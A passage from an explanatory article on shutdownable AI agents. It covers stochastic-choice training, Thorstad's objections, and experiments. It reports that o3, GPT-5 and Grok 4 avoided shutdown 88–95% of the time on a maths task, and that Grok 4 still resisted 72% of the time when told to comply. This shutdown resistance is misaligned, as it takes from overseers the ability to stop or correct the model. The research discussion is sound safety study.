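To train such agents, researchers lower the reward when an agent keeps choosing histories of the same length. The agent then does best by choosing randomly between the lengths and pursuing its goal as well as it can within each one. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. found that simple agents learned to do this while collecting coins on a grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger learning agents and language models. They report that the share of prompts on which the model's most likely choice was to influence shutdown fell from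 59% to 1% for a Qwen model and from 53% to 0% for a Llama model.

Thorstad objects that the method sacrifices too much performance. Suppose an agent can either collect 1 coin before it shuts down, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100. The trained agent chooses each option half the time, so it averages 50.5. It still gets a perfect score on the researchers' measure of usefulness, because that measure compares it only with the best result for each shutdown time.

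The loss is real, but it comes from the agent declining to extend its own operation, which is what the training is for. If the designer wants the extra coins, she can keep the agent running herself. The objection is stronger for an agent that must keep itself working far from any human, such as a probe that recharges its own batteries.

He also questions whether the method is necessary. The theorem concerns an agent that has not been asked to shut down. A request is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about what people want may comply for that reason, like the robot described earlier that let its owner decide. If the domain includes the request as part of the agent's history, the agent can also prefer complying with the request to ignoring it, even if it would otherwise rather keep running. This requires the agent to care about people's wishes, whereas Thornley wants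 protection in case it does not.

The evidence on current systems is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88–95% of the time. With an instruction to comply in the prompt, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test by researchers at DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting completely once given instructions on how to comply. The models all date from 2025 and the tasks were harmless, so the results are weak evidence about newer agents with more at stake.
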